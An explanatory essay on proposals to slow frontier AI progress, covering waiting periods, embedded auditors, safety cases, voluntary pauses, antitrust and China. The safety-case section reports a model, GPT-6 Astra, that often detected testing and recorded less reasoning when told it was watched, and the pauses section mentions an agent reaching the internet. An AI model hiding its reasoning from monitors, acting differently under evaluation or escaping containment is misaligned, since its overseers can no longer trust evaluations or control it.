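GovAI lists a speed limit on the growth of capabilities among the options that governments should develop. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier AI companies that would include such a limit, along with requirements for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

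Anthropic's 14-day rule is a shorter, voluntary version. Amodei calls it an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company may extend it over time.

Lifland estimated how much such rules would delay the first two of three stages of AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to the third in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

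| Stage | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The delays are fairly short because researchers continue working during each wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If all research stopped for 60 days after each new model, ten models would add 600 days. Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". But a control rod can stop a nuclear reaction, while by these estimates a 60-day wait would set AI back by only about one doubling of the time horizon at the recent pace.

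Gould and Bostock point out that neither wait would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement does not confirm that the model is right. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. A law that covered only significantly more capable models might let a company advance in many steps, each too small to trigger the wait.

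Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He also favours limiting the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Such a limit would restrain research with both old and new models, and inspectors could probably count chips more easily than judge whether one model was significantly better than another.

### Auditors and safety cases

Embedded auditors work inside an AI company and report on it to outsiders. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could notice a danger sooner and check whether the company keeps its promises, though they would not slow AI progress directly. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, and by the end of November it had started to work with them. GovAI wants companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their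 systems are improving, how they divide their research spending, and which high-stakes decisions involve AI.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the promise but doubts that companies are fully keeping it. Even a company with good intentions has trade secrets to protect, he writes, so evaluators get less access than employees. He also worries about mandatory risk reports, because he cannot see how to write a requirement that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another that it actually follows.

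Better access would speed up detection but not necessarily the decision that follows, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face showed. An auditor who sees a warning sign needs to be able to report it to someone who can stop the work.

Requiring a *safety case* would make further work depend on evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and in September 2026 OpenAI suggested requiring one before training continues. Unlike a fixed wait, this requirement would allow more time when the danger was harder to rule out. It would also apply before deployment, when most of the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

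The weakness of requiring a safety case before release is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for a very capable model. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could detect about half the time that researchers were testing it, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A strict regulator would have had to block Astra for lack of proof, while a company judging its own case could approve almost anything.

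Lifland therefore thinks safety cases are the wrong way to set the pace of AI development for now. He still wants governments to have the power to block dangerous training and releases. He expects governments to make disputed judgments, but prefers this to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

### Pauses and promises

Companies have also paused or delayed work on their own. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to better protect the weights against theft and improve its alignment work.

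A pause of this kind barely delays dangerous capabilities if other research continues. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay in pre-training would delay them by two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The six weeks would still be useful for repairs, because a security team could spend all of that time protecting the next model's weights, even if the industry reached its next milestone almost on schedule. The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on what the developer repairs. OpenAI's first pause, for example, did not prevent another agent from reaching the internet in September.

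Outsiders can't easily check how long a pause lasted, or whether it happened at all. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for its new model or will see when pre-training starts. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its October filing to sell shares. The blog takes the filing as evidence that the company did postpone something, since a false statement there would carry legal risk, but only Anthropic knows the dates. The company kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models on 9 November.

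Amodei also described a longer sacrifice in October, writing that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. That is about as long as open-weight models take to catch up overall.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communications scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting companies decide how fast AI development should go. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leading company could benefit from rules that hold everyone in place. This is a reason to want an independent regulator, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be a mistake. Amodei also says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

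Companies can withdraw promises, too. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause on those grounds unless it had a significant lead. Two months later, it announced a model that it withheld from general release because it considered the model too dangerous, so dropping the pledge did not end its caution. But outsiders had less reason to expect the company to pause if a competitor was close behind.

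### What competitors would do

Rodriguez explains why companies that agree they should slow down still don't want to go first. Each week that one waits, its rivals can release a better model and attract its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025, OpenAI revised its safety rules to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection.

An agreement between the companies could solve this problem, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow down as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act forbids. A law that encourages joint research offers only partial protection. The firm considers government involvement important and says companies may need a new law that exempts such agreements.

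A law that slowed all American companies would not apply to Chinese ones. ChinaTalk argues that many people overestimate how much ground the United States would lose. If having 16 times the computing power gives a 13-month lead, each halving of that advantage shortens the lead by a little over three months. American companies could then give up half their computing power and keep roughly half of their present seven-month lead, but giving up three quarters would eliminate almost all of it. This rough estimate does not account for Chinese companies also slowing down because they would have fewer American advances to copy.

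A modest slowdown therefore looks possible without China's agreement, but a long one doesn't. Lifland wants the American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious. Meanwhile, he wants their government to try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would want the companies to resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

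People who want a global pause disagree about whether one company should stop on its own. The writer Scott Alexander fears that if the most careful developers leave and, as is likely, nobody agrees to a global pause, humanity will be worse off. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that employees who resign and raise the alarm do change things. Whether a company should stop on its own depends partly on how much safer the careful companies are than those that would replace them.

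### The cost of waiting

Slower progress would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. But Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models, people could keep using today's, which could still transform science and medicine.

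About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would allow roughly 30 million preventable deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% could justify a year's delay if it removed just a twenty-fifth of that risk. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could not justify the delay on these grounds, even if it removed the risk entirely. Both would also have to consider how developers would use the year, because the delay would cause just as many deaths if they made no progress on safety.
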